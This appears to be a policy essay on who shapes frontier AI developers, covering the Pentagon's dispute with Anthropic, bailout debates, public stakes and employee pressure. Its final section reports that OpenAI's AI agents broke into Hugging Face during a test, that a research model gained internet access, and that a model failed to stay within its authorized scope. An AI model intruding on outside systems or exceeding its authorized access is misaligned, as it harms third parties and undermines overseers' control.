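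Private companies still pay for many of China's best models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund whose founder paid for its early work, and Alibaba promised in 2025 to spend about $53 billion over three years on cloud and AI infrastructure. But since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to register them with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment, whether or not they have taken public money. The government's control therefore depends much more on its legal powers than on its investments.

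### What happened when other funders replaced federal money

American limits on embryonic stem cell research are a useful precedent because the government refused to fund research that remained legal. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support work only on embryonic stem cell lines (self-renewing colonies of cells) that already existed. Scientists had to destroy embryos to create new lines, and many Americans considered that destruction wrong. About 20 of the approved lines turned out to be usable.

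Researchers with private money could continue the work. A team at Harvard created 17 new stem cell lines without federal funds and gave them away to other researchers. But a laboratory that also had federal grants had to keep this work separate from its federally funded work, so some universities bought a second set of equipment or used separate rooms.

In November 2004, 59% of California voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research over about ten years. That averaged $300 million a year, while NIH was spending roughly $40 million a year on human embryonic stem cell research. In the earlier formula, r was well above 1, so the federal limits led to far more spending than they prevented. But the state money arrived slowly, because lawsuits kept California from selling most of the bonds until 2007. President Obama lifted the federal limits in 2009.

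In *Growing Stem Cells*, Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern (2012) used citations to estimate that American stem cell research fell 35% to 40% below the level expected without the funding limits, mostly between 2001 and 2003. It then recovered, led by researchers at elite universities and those with partners abroad. The limits therefore delayed the research and moved some of it to richer institutions.

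If Congress ended all federal support for AI research, companies could within months replace the support for work they found commercially useful, without waiting for a ballot measure. They would probably leave gaps in basic science and independent testing. California's measure also prohibited funding for human reproductive cloning and barred researchers from paying women more than their expenses for their eggs. Voters could insist on those terms because they were paying for the research, but they would have no such leverage over research that Google or OpenAI took over.

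## The government as customer, lender and shareholder

The federal government pays frontier developers mostly by buying their products, not through research grants. It could gain more influence by lending to them or owning shares in them. How much it can demand depends on what a developer would lose by refusing. Officials can use this influence for purposes that many voters would reject.

### What a government contract is worth

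In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Nine months of it would bring in at most $75 million, and Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion:

75 million ÷ 33.2 billion ≈ 0.2%

The Pentagon has more power over Anthropic than a customer this small normally would, because it also buys from thousands of other companies, some of which build Claude into their products. If it makes them choose between Anthropic and their military contracts, most will drop Anthropic.

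Anthropic told a federal court that a full ban could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the agreement's yearly value. A large estimate helped Anthropic's lawsuit, but more than a hundred corporate customers did contact the company with doubts after the government announced a ban, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

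### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 without complaining that its terms endangered anyone. The terms for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

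In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude and let the department use it "for all lawful uses". The following January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include such a clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI makes possible.

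Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to drop its restrictions on the use of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and military contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

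On February 26, Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Amodei told his staff that the deal's protections were "safety theater", according to a news report in the court record. In July, OpenAI said its contracts prohibited mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", as Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports.

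These limits sound much like the ones the Pentagon refused to accept from Anthropic, but the definitions may differ. A contract can allow every lawful use and still ban "mass surveillance" if it defines the term as surveillance that is already illegal. If OpenAI's contract does this, its ban adds nothing to the law and would weaken whenever the law did. Outsiders would need to read the full contracts to know whether OpenAI obtained a stronger ban.

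Anthropic's limits were fragile too. They were contract terms, which the company could enforce only by going to court or ending the relationship. It could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), adds that the ethical "constitution" Anthropic published for Claude does not necessarily apply to its military models.

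### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon based its designation on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures that month and ruled against most of them on August 27. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the other law, and it upheld that designation on September 25.

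| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Defense procurement provision dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile intent needed? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | Designation and wider ban struck down | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

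Lin found plenty of evidence that the government was retaliating. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote in a memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." Government lawyers later abandoned the claim that Anthropic could secretly access Claude once the military had installed it. Lin ruled that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked but could not punish one for its opinions.

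The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon much more latitude. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. Lin had considered what appear to be the same two episodes and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, that Anthropic had helped fix the problem, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation.

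The majority also excused the Pentagon for not following the required procedures before excluding a supplier, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the 2018 law required malicious intent, as Lin had found the older law did.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing because it has reversed decisions favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts but cannot order contractors to end all business with Anthropic.

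The dispute has not visibly slowed Anthropic's growth. The company's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026), an opinion piece. That leaves $16.9 billion for the third quarter alone. Anthropic still claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian news report. A company growing this fast could have lost that much business and still increased its revenue. Lin suspended the broadest measures within a month, so nobody knows how a complete ban would have affected Anthropic.

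### Whose wishes was the Pentagon enforcing?

The Pentagon did change what developers do. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions to keep the Pentagon's business, and Hegseth's order requires its competitors to accept "any lawful use" if they want military contracts. But these changes loosened limits that a company had placed on its own product. Government buying power may not make AI companies more cautious, because some officials want them to be less so.

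Most of the public probably did not want this, although the evidence is indirect. The AP-NORC poll found strong support for government action to keep AI under human control, but it did not cover military contracts, and some respondents may trust generals more than technology executives. Claude topped Apple's free app chart in the days after the ban, which suggests sympathy, but only among people who download chatbots.

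Organized opinion more clearly favored Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups and the technology industry's trade associations. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed one. People who file briefs in appeals courts aren't a representative sample of voters, but the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute and the technology trade associations rarely all take the same side.

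The Pentagon also makes a democratic argument. Hegseth said that the president and the American people should decide how the armed forces operate, "not unelected tech executives". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Joel Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier with control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

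This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy AI from another company, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. But that reason does not justify barring an airline-parts manufacturer from using Claude for its accounts. Voters did not specifically choose unrestricted military AI either, since Hegseth introduced the policy in a memo. Abiri argues that legislatures and treaties should govern the use of AI to pick bombing targets, rather than leaving it to the moral courage of one chief executive. Congress could write limits that bind the Pentagon and every supplier. OpenAI says it would support legislation on the riskiest military uses.

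The government's dependence on Claude weakened its threats. American forces kept using the model in the Iran war after Trump's order because it was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove quickly. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual cybersecurity skills, and agencies including the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael calling Mythos "a separate national security moment" in May, but he was still calling Anthropic a supply chain risk in November.

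Other developers have learned that a restriction on use can count as a security threat. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the ruling could let the government use a law associated with hostile suppliers against American companies whose terms conflict with what it wants. The government is also using such powers more often. Howard and Lerman (2026), in *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence*, give its new restrictions on the Chinese company DeepSeek as the latest example. A developer deciding whether to add a third red line will consider this risk.

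### How a backstop lowers borrowing costs

Governments can also help developers borrow. A backstop is a promise to cover a private borrower's debts if the borrower cannot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data center company wants to borrow $1 billion for a year. Lenders can earn 4% on safe government bonds. They think the company has a 5% chance of defaulting, in which case they would recover half of what they lent. The interest rate r has to make the loan worth as much to them, on average, as the bonds:

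0.95 × (1 + r) + 0.05 × 0.5 = 1.04, so r ≈ 6.8%

With a full government guarantee, lenders would accept 4%, which would save the company about $28 million in interest. The company would be just as likely to default, and if it did, the government would owe lenders the missing $540 million. A 5% chance of losing $540 million has an expected cost of $27 million. The guarantee therefore moves the risk to taxpayers without reducing it, although in most years it appears to cost nothing.

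The expected cost is also misleading if many borrowers fail together. A government that guaranteed $100 billion of similar loans would expect to lose $2.7 billion. But if the AI market crashed and all the borrowers defaulted, it would lose $54 billion at once, probably during a recession.

A guarantee can also let a company build more with the same amount of its own money. If lenders will finance 60% of a project, a company with $10 billion can build a $25 billion project. If a guarantee makes them willing to finance 90%, the company can build a $100 billion project. This could affect the pace of AI development more than the lower interest rate does.

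Officials can demand substantial concessions in return for financial support. When Congress guaranteed up to $1.5 billion in loans to the carmaker Chrysler in 1979, it required concessions from workers, banks and suppliers, and created a board to oversee the rescue. The government also received warrants to buy Chrysler shares at a low price, and later sold the warrants at a profit. A guarantee for a frontier AI developer could similarly require outside safety tests or a limit on training. Chrysler accepted its terms because it was running out of money and had no better offer.

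### The remark that OpenAI withdrew

At a Wall Street Journal event on November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps the government to help finance its chips. She mentioned a federal "backstop" and described both advantages of a guarantee. OpenAI had by then committed to about $1.4 trillion of computing over eight years, far more than it could pay from its revenue.

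Critics on the left and right objected immediately. Friar wrote that night that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". The next day David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and said that other companies would replace any developer that failed. Sam Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers, but he acknowledged discussing loan guarantees for American chip factories. OpenAI had also asked the White House in October to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centers and servers.

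The public reaction made it much harder for the administration to offer OpenAI an explicit guarantee, but the company kept its plans and continued to seek private money. It is hard to say whether OpenAI gave anything up, since the administration might have refused a guarantee anyway.

Members of Congress expressed the same hostility a year later. On October 29, 2026, Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced H.Res. 1642 with Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the Financial Services Committee. Manríquez (2026) reports in *‘Let Them Fail’* that 13 House Democrats backed it. They want failing AI companies to go through bankruptcy, executives to give back their gains, and public help to go to workers. The resolution would put the House on record against emergency loans and capital injections.

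A draft for the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) compares AI companies' debts with the borrowing that led to the 2008 financial crisis. It also criticizes circular financing, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. For example, a chip company might invest in a developer that spends the money on its chips. One company's failure can then spread to several others, which makes a rescue more tempting.

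The resolution would be nonbinding even if it passed, and it expires with this Congress in January. But Waters will probably lead the committee when Democrats take control of the House. Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff plans a similar measure. Some conservatives agree with these Democrats. The opinion piece with Anthropic's half-year figures, also written for Townhall, a conservative site, urges Republicans to adopt the no-bailout position as a free-market policy.

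Opposing a bailout is easier before a crisis than during one. Congress restricted the Federal Reserve's emergency lending after 2008, but the government still found ways to support markets in 2020 and to protect Silicon Valley Bank's large depositors in 2023. A legislator who votes against bailouts now may change her mind when pension funds are losing money and a data center in her district has stopped paying its workers.

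Companies can also get help that voters don't recognize as a bailout. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use the legal scholar Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules and tax relief. They count as covert a permitting bill that the Senate approved in November and a regulatory exemption for some data center debt. Their use of "bailout" may be too broad, since a company can benefit from faster permits without being in financial trouble. But they are right that opponents of a guarantee could defeat it and miss the smaller forms of help.

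The Pentagon is considering lending up to $15 billion to Hadrian Automation, a manufacturing startup backed by Donald Trump Jr.'s venture firm, according to ProPublica reporting cited in Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. Hadrian plans to build automated weapons factories. It does not develop AGI, but the proposal shows that the administration will consider lending a young company more than it is worth when officials see a military purpose.

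### Has public hostility made private money dearer?

If lenders expect the government to rescue AI companies, they will charge less for loans even without a formal guarantee. In the earlier example, suppose lenders think there is a 50% chance that the government would repay them in full after a default. Their chance of a loss would fall from 5% to 2.5%, and they would charge about 5.4% interest. If angry voters persuaded them that the chance of a rescue was only 20%, they would charge about 6.3%. Public hostility would raise the company's interest rate by almost a percentage point without any new law.

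The effect on the whole industry would probably be small. An increase of 0.9 percentage points on the $218 billion of bonds that five big technology companies issued in the first nine months of 2026 would cost them about $2 billion a year. Amazon and Microsoft are also much safer borrowers than the company in the example, so their rates would rise less. The change would have a larger effect on a younger company with heavy debts and little profit.

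Market movements so far do not show whether this has happened. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, closed at $97.17, and traded at about $88 before the market opened the next day. Schiff's article calling for Congress to rule out a bailout and Michael's television comments appeared at about the same time. But the Nasdaq was having its worst week since 2020, and a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive had already hurt AI shares. A better test would compare the bond yields of AI companies with those of equally risky companies outside AI, just before and after news that made a bailout less likely.

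### What a public stake would control

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. It paid $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, mostly by converting grants it had already promised the company. But it took no board seat or special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

Under the deal, the government can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. This discourages Intel from selling the factories, because the purchase would leave its other shareholders with a smaller share of the company.

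The rights attached to a government's stake in a company can matter far more than its size. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the U.S. government took a single "golden share" that lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or shifting production abroad. A golden share in a frontier AI developer could require the government's consent before a very large training run or the release of a dangerous model. A 10 percent stake on the terms the government has with Intel would mostly give the public some of the profits.

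Altman offered the government 5% of OpenAI, and the administration considered the offer, according to a Townhall opinion piece. The article objects that officials would hesitate to let a company fail if the government owned part of it. They might also hesitate to regulate it strictly, since any rule that reduced its value would cost the Treasury money.

Altman proposed a much broader form of public ownership in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares, which a national fund would distribute to adult citizens. If people kept their shares, they would together own about 22% of each company after ten years (1 − 0.975^10). The main objection is that citizens would share the gains but not gain control, because each would have a tiny holding and many would sell it.

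Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that private companies could not safely handle superhuman AI and that the US government would have to take charge of its development. Buying a controlling 51% stake in Anthropic alone would cost the government $765 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of the company's share sale. That is more than the four largest spenders planned to invest in 2026.

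The stronger objection to government ownership is the power it would give the president. If the administration had owned Anthropic in February 2026, it could have removed the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons with an internal memo. Nobody would have refused publicly, and there might have been no lawsuit. Congress could instead create a public corporation with an independent board, but it would have to protect the board from a president who disliked its decisions.

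In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests leaving AGI development to private companies and letting people, funds and governments around the world buy shares in the leading ones. Each company would operate under the laws of its home country. Foreigners would then have a reason to want these companies to succeed. Bostrom does not claim that this model is ideal, but he argues that it may be fairer than a national effort like the Manhattan Project and quicker to set up than an international laboratory.

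Selling shares favors people with money. Someone with $500 could have bought six of Anthropic's roughly 18 billion shares at the offering price. A sovereign wealth fund could buy millions, and most of the world's people could buy none. Foreign shareholders would also depend on the company's home government to respect their rights. Bostrom's plan relies on governments' reluctance to break corporate and property law, but the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that this reluctance has limits when officials invoke national security.

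The government also has compulsory powers that don't depend on being a customer or owner. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defense orders ahead of other customers' orders. President Biden also used the act in a 2023 executive order that made developers report on their most powerful models, but President Trump revoked the order. Lawyers could argue for years about whether the act can force a company to sell a product on terms it has never offered, or to retrain a model. The president's power to seize private property is also limited. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War.

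### The airliner that Congress stopped

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to developing a supersonic airliner, partly to compete with Concorde, which Britain and France had agreed to build. Boeing won the design competition at the end of 1966. The government was to pay about 90% of the prototypes' cost and recover its money from later sales.

Opponents cared most about the sonic boom. In 1964 the government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months, producing 1,253 booms. About a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could never learn to live with the noise. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967, and environmental groups joined the campaign. In the Senate, William Proxmire attacked the project as a waste of public money.

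On March 24, 1971, the Senate voted 51 to 46 against paying for more work, despite President Nixon's support for the project. The House had rejected the money a few days earlier. Boeing stopped work and laid off thousands of people. It had borrowed heavily to develop the 747 and could not find private investors to replace the government.

The government supplied 90% of the funding for Boeing's project, and nobody replaced that money after the government withdrew it (g = 0.9 and r = 0 in the formula for research funding). Boeing then gave up its own 10%, so the whole project ended. Anthropic would lose about 0.2% of its revenue if the Pentagon stopped buying from it and did nothing else.

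The airliner's opponents also had an easier task in Congress. The project needed new money, so its supporters had to win a vote in both chambers, while its opponents could stop it by winning in one. Frontier developers can continue without any vote, so their opponents have to pass a law, which usually requires 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

Congress rejected the argument that the United States should fund a supersonic airliner because rivals would build one anyway. Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, but its manufacturers sold so few that the United States lost little by staying out. Legislators would find it harder to take that chance with AGI if they believed the first country to build it would gain a lasting military advantage.

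In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration banned civilian supersonic flight over land. The ban lasted much longer than the funding cut and removed much of the market for any private successor. Boom Supersonic, a startup with private investors, flew a small supersonic test aircraft in January 2025, and that June Trump ordered the agency to lift the ban. Flight restrictions like this one constrain a company that can raise its own money more than the loss of government funding does.

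If private investors lost interest, developers would be in a position closer to Boeing's. Anthropic's fundraising in November more than covered the computing bills due within twelve months, so it does not need a public loan. A developer facing similar bills after a market crash might accept almost any condition the government attached to a rescue, including limits on training that Congress had never managed to pass. Legislators who had promised never to bail out an AI company would then have to choose between keeping that promise and using their strongest leverage yet.

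## Decisions inside the companies

Once a frontier developer has money, chips and data centers, its executives usually decide when to train a model, whether to release it and how to use it. Employees, customers and owners can try to change those decisions without any new law. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work, and their reasons for doing so are the best available evidence of who influences the companies.

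### What employees can refuse

Unlike voters, employees can refuse to work on a project. In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to find objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter demanding that Google pull out, and about a dozen resigned. On June 1 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. A week later Google promised not to build AI for weapons.

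Google gave up work it had wanted, but the Pentagon turned to other suppliers, including Palantir. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons. A year later, according to Abiri, American forces in the Iran war were using Claude inside Palantir's Maven platform to help identify targets. The employees had changed Google's conduct for almost seven years but had not kept AI out of military targeting.

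OpenAI's staff had much more leverage in November 2023, after the board fired Sam Altman. *Employee Power Play Puts Altman, Brockman Back At The Helm Of OpenAI* (Catacora, 2023) reports that over 730 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and that he was back five days after his removal. The threat was credible because Microsoft had announced a new research team for Altman to lead (Fortune, 2023). Many employees also expected to sell shares in a deal that his removal endangered. The staff used their leverage to overrule the nonprofit board, whose job was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit.

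Individual resignations have achieved less, because a company can replace a few specialists but can't replace almost all of its staff at once. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, left in 2024 and said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI dissolved his team and continued its work.

In 2026, OpenAI employees helped change the political giving of their president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light regulation of AI, had said that he and his wife would give it $50 million, half of it that year. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June he told staff on Slack that the couple had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He added that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the group had become.

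Brockman probably backed out before Alex Bores lost his primary on June 23, although NDTV Profit says he did so afterward. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that OpenAI's strategy chief showed employees a blog post about the company's political views on June 1. Stan says Brockman's message came ten days after OpenAI published the post, so if the company published it right away, he sent the message on about June 11.

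Staff pressure is the most likely reason for his decision, though he was writing to the people who had complained and may have wanted to please them. The super PAC had expected the money by the end of March, so he was already late. It also had $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and didn't run out of money. The employees had affected a political campaign, but not the models OpenAI trained.

Employees had less influence over military work. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to resist Pentagon pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The letter didn't stop OpenAI from working with the Pentagon. The public was closer to the employees' position on at least one question. Quinnipiac University found that 51% of Americans opposed using AI to select military targets and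 36% supported it.

The biggest staff campaign of 2026 concerned the speed of AI development. On July 28, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy saved on GitHub that day, lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

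The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down, according to the text in Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They did not ask any company to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes this as a request for the ability to brake and says the signatories disagree with one another. One OpenAI researcher wrote that humanity had to slow the race "to survive", while a policy expert who had talked to many of the signatories told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

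Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Mowshowitz quotes the company's endorsement. Because management helped write the petition, it is poor evidence that employees forced management to do anything. It does show that many of the people building these models think competition prevents any one company from slowing down alone.

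### Why customers keep buying

Customers have put little pressure on developers to slow down. Quinnipiac University found that the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, even as opinion of AI worsened. Anthropic's revenue also kept growing quickly.

Some critics of AI have also used it. In the survey, 27% of respondents said they had never used AI tools, so about 73% had. Since 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, at least 28% of adults must have both used AI and held that view (73 + 55 − 100).

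Someone who gives up a chatbot loses its help at once and has almost no effect on how AI develops. Even if a million people cancelled $20-a-month subscriptions, Anthropic would lose $60 million a quarter, less than 0.4% of its third-quarter revenue. Many people also use AI because an employer bought it or a search engine shows its answers automatically.

Some users seem to manage their doubts by not believing everything they read. Only 21% of Quinnipiac's respondents trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. People also worry more about society than about themselves. Seventy percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of workers worried it might make their own job obsolete.

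People who object to one developer can easily switch to another. When Claude topped Apple's app chart after the Pentagon ban, sympathetic customers were giving business to a frontier developer, so their protest did nothing to slow the industry.

European shoppers had a much larger effect on genetically modified (GM) food in the late 1990s. From 1996, the British supermarkets Sainsbury's and Safeway sold a cheap tomato purée labelled as made from GM tomatoes, and it sold well. But in 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. Other scientists criticized his work, but newspapers took up the story and campaigners put pressure on the supermarkets. By the end of 1999, most of the big British chains had promised to remove GM ingredients from their own-brand food. The European Union approved no new GM crops from late 1998 until 2004.

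The supermarkets gave up little by removing GM ingredients, because GM soya had no noticeable benefit for shoppers and ordinary soya was available. Each chain also feared losing customers to a competitor that acted first. A few large buyers could therefore reject the technology for millions of people, most of whom never had to boycott anything. Their decisions also affected developers abroad. In 2004 the American company Monsanto shelved a GM wheat, partly because farmers feared that European and Japanese buyers would refuse it.

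The rejection was weakest where shoppers couldn't see GM products. European farmers kept feeding imported GM soya to their animals, and the law did not require a label on the meat.

AI has no close equivalent of the supermarkets. Microsoft, Google and Apple control much of the software people use, but they also offer AI products. Many users can tell when a chatbot improves, so a company that refused to offer the latest model would deny its customers something they want. Banks and hospitals come closest to the supermarkets' position, because they could make safety tests a condition of buying. But they would have little reason to care about a model that its developer uses only internally.

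### Owners, charters and the courts

Because OpenAI began as a charity, two public officials had unusual power over its structure. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, can go to court to protect charitable assets. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit with a public purpose. The plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control.

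The officials let the restructuring go ahead that October on several conditions:

- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- When those directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can stop the release of a model.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice of major changes to its governance.

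This is good evidence of a constraint, because OpenAI had published a different plan and changed it under pressure from officials who could have sued. But at the time of the restructuring, nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. The right to stop a release is a much weaker check if the people who hold it also approved the product plan. OpenAI's August and September posts about the 2026 pauses do not mention the committee, so they provide no evidence that the committee has used this power.

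Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, also tried to hold it to its original purpose. He sued its leaders, accusing them of betraying the charity he had funded. In May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The trial therefore did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises.

A stock market listing gives outsiders more information and new ways to sue. Anthropic must now publish accounts every quarter, and investors can sue if it misleads them about a serious risk. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, shareholders in an unlisted public benefit corporation need at least 2% of the shares to sue directors for failing to balance profit and public purpose. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's share sale, a 2% stake would be worth $30 billion. In a listed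 company, shares worth $2 million are enough. Winning would still be hard, since the law gives directors wide discretion over how to balance the two.

The listing also gives more people a reason to oppose a slowdown, because shareholders, including employees, would lose money if a long pause drove the price down. In 2023 Anthropic set up a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose a majority of its directors. The trust limits what shareholders can demand, but they can still sell their shares.

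### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

Neither Congress nor a court ordered any of the 2026 pauses. Each followed a security failure or a worrying test result, but the companies also had other reasons to be careful.

| Decision | Duration | Company's or reported reason | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training after July | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Its research systems needed better security | Legal liability, federal officials |
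| OpenAI delays parts of Astra in August | Less than four weeks from announcement to first release | The model might be unusually good at hacking | Federal officials, fear of misuse claims |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training and outside cyber tests | Several weeks | It needed to improve security and alignment | Legal liability, planned share sale |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models in September | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access | Investigations, public anger |
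| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October release canceled | In tests it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | Investigations, legal liability |

OpenAI's first pause came after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI immediately stopped research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score, on new models intended for release. It did not restart its largest run until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

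Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had moved resources toward safety. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued during the slowdown.

OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing power as running them. If these statements are accurate, the company accepted delays and a continuing expense that it had previously avoided.

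The July petition probably didn't cause the first pause, since OpenAI began shutting off risky work as soon as it discovered the break-in, about a week before employees published it. Individual employees may have argued for a pause earlier, but the public record doesn't show it.

Legal liability is harder to rule out as a reason for the pause. Nolan reports that Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the break-in before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. If OpenAI had left the same systems running and a second break-in had followed, it would have had great difficulty defending itself. Its lawyers and safety researchers could therefore have recommended the same pause for different reasons.

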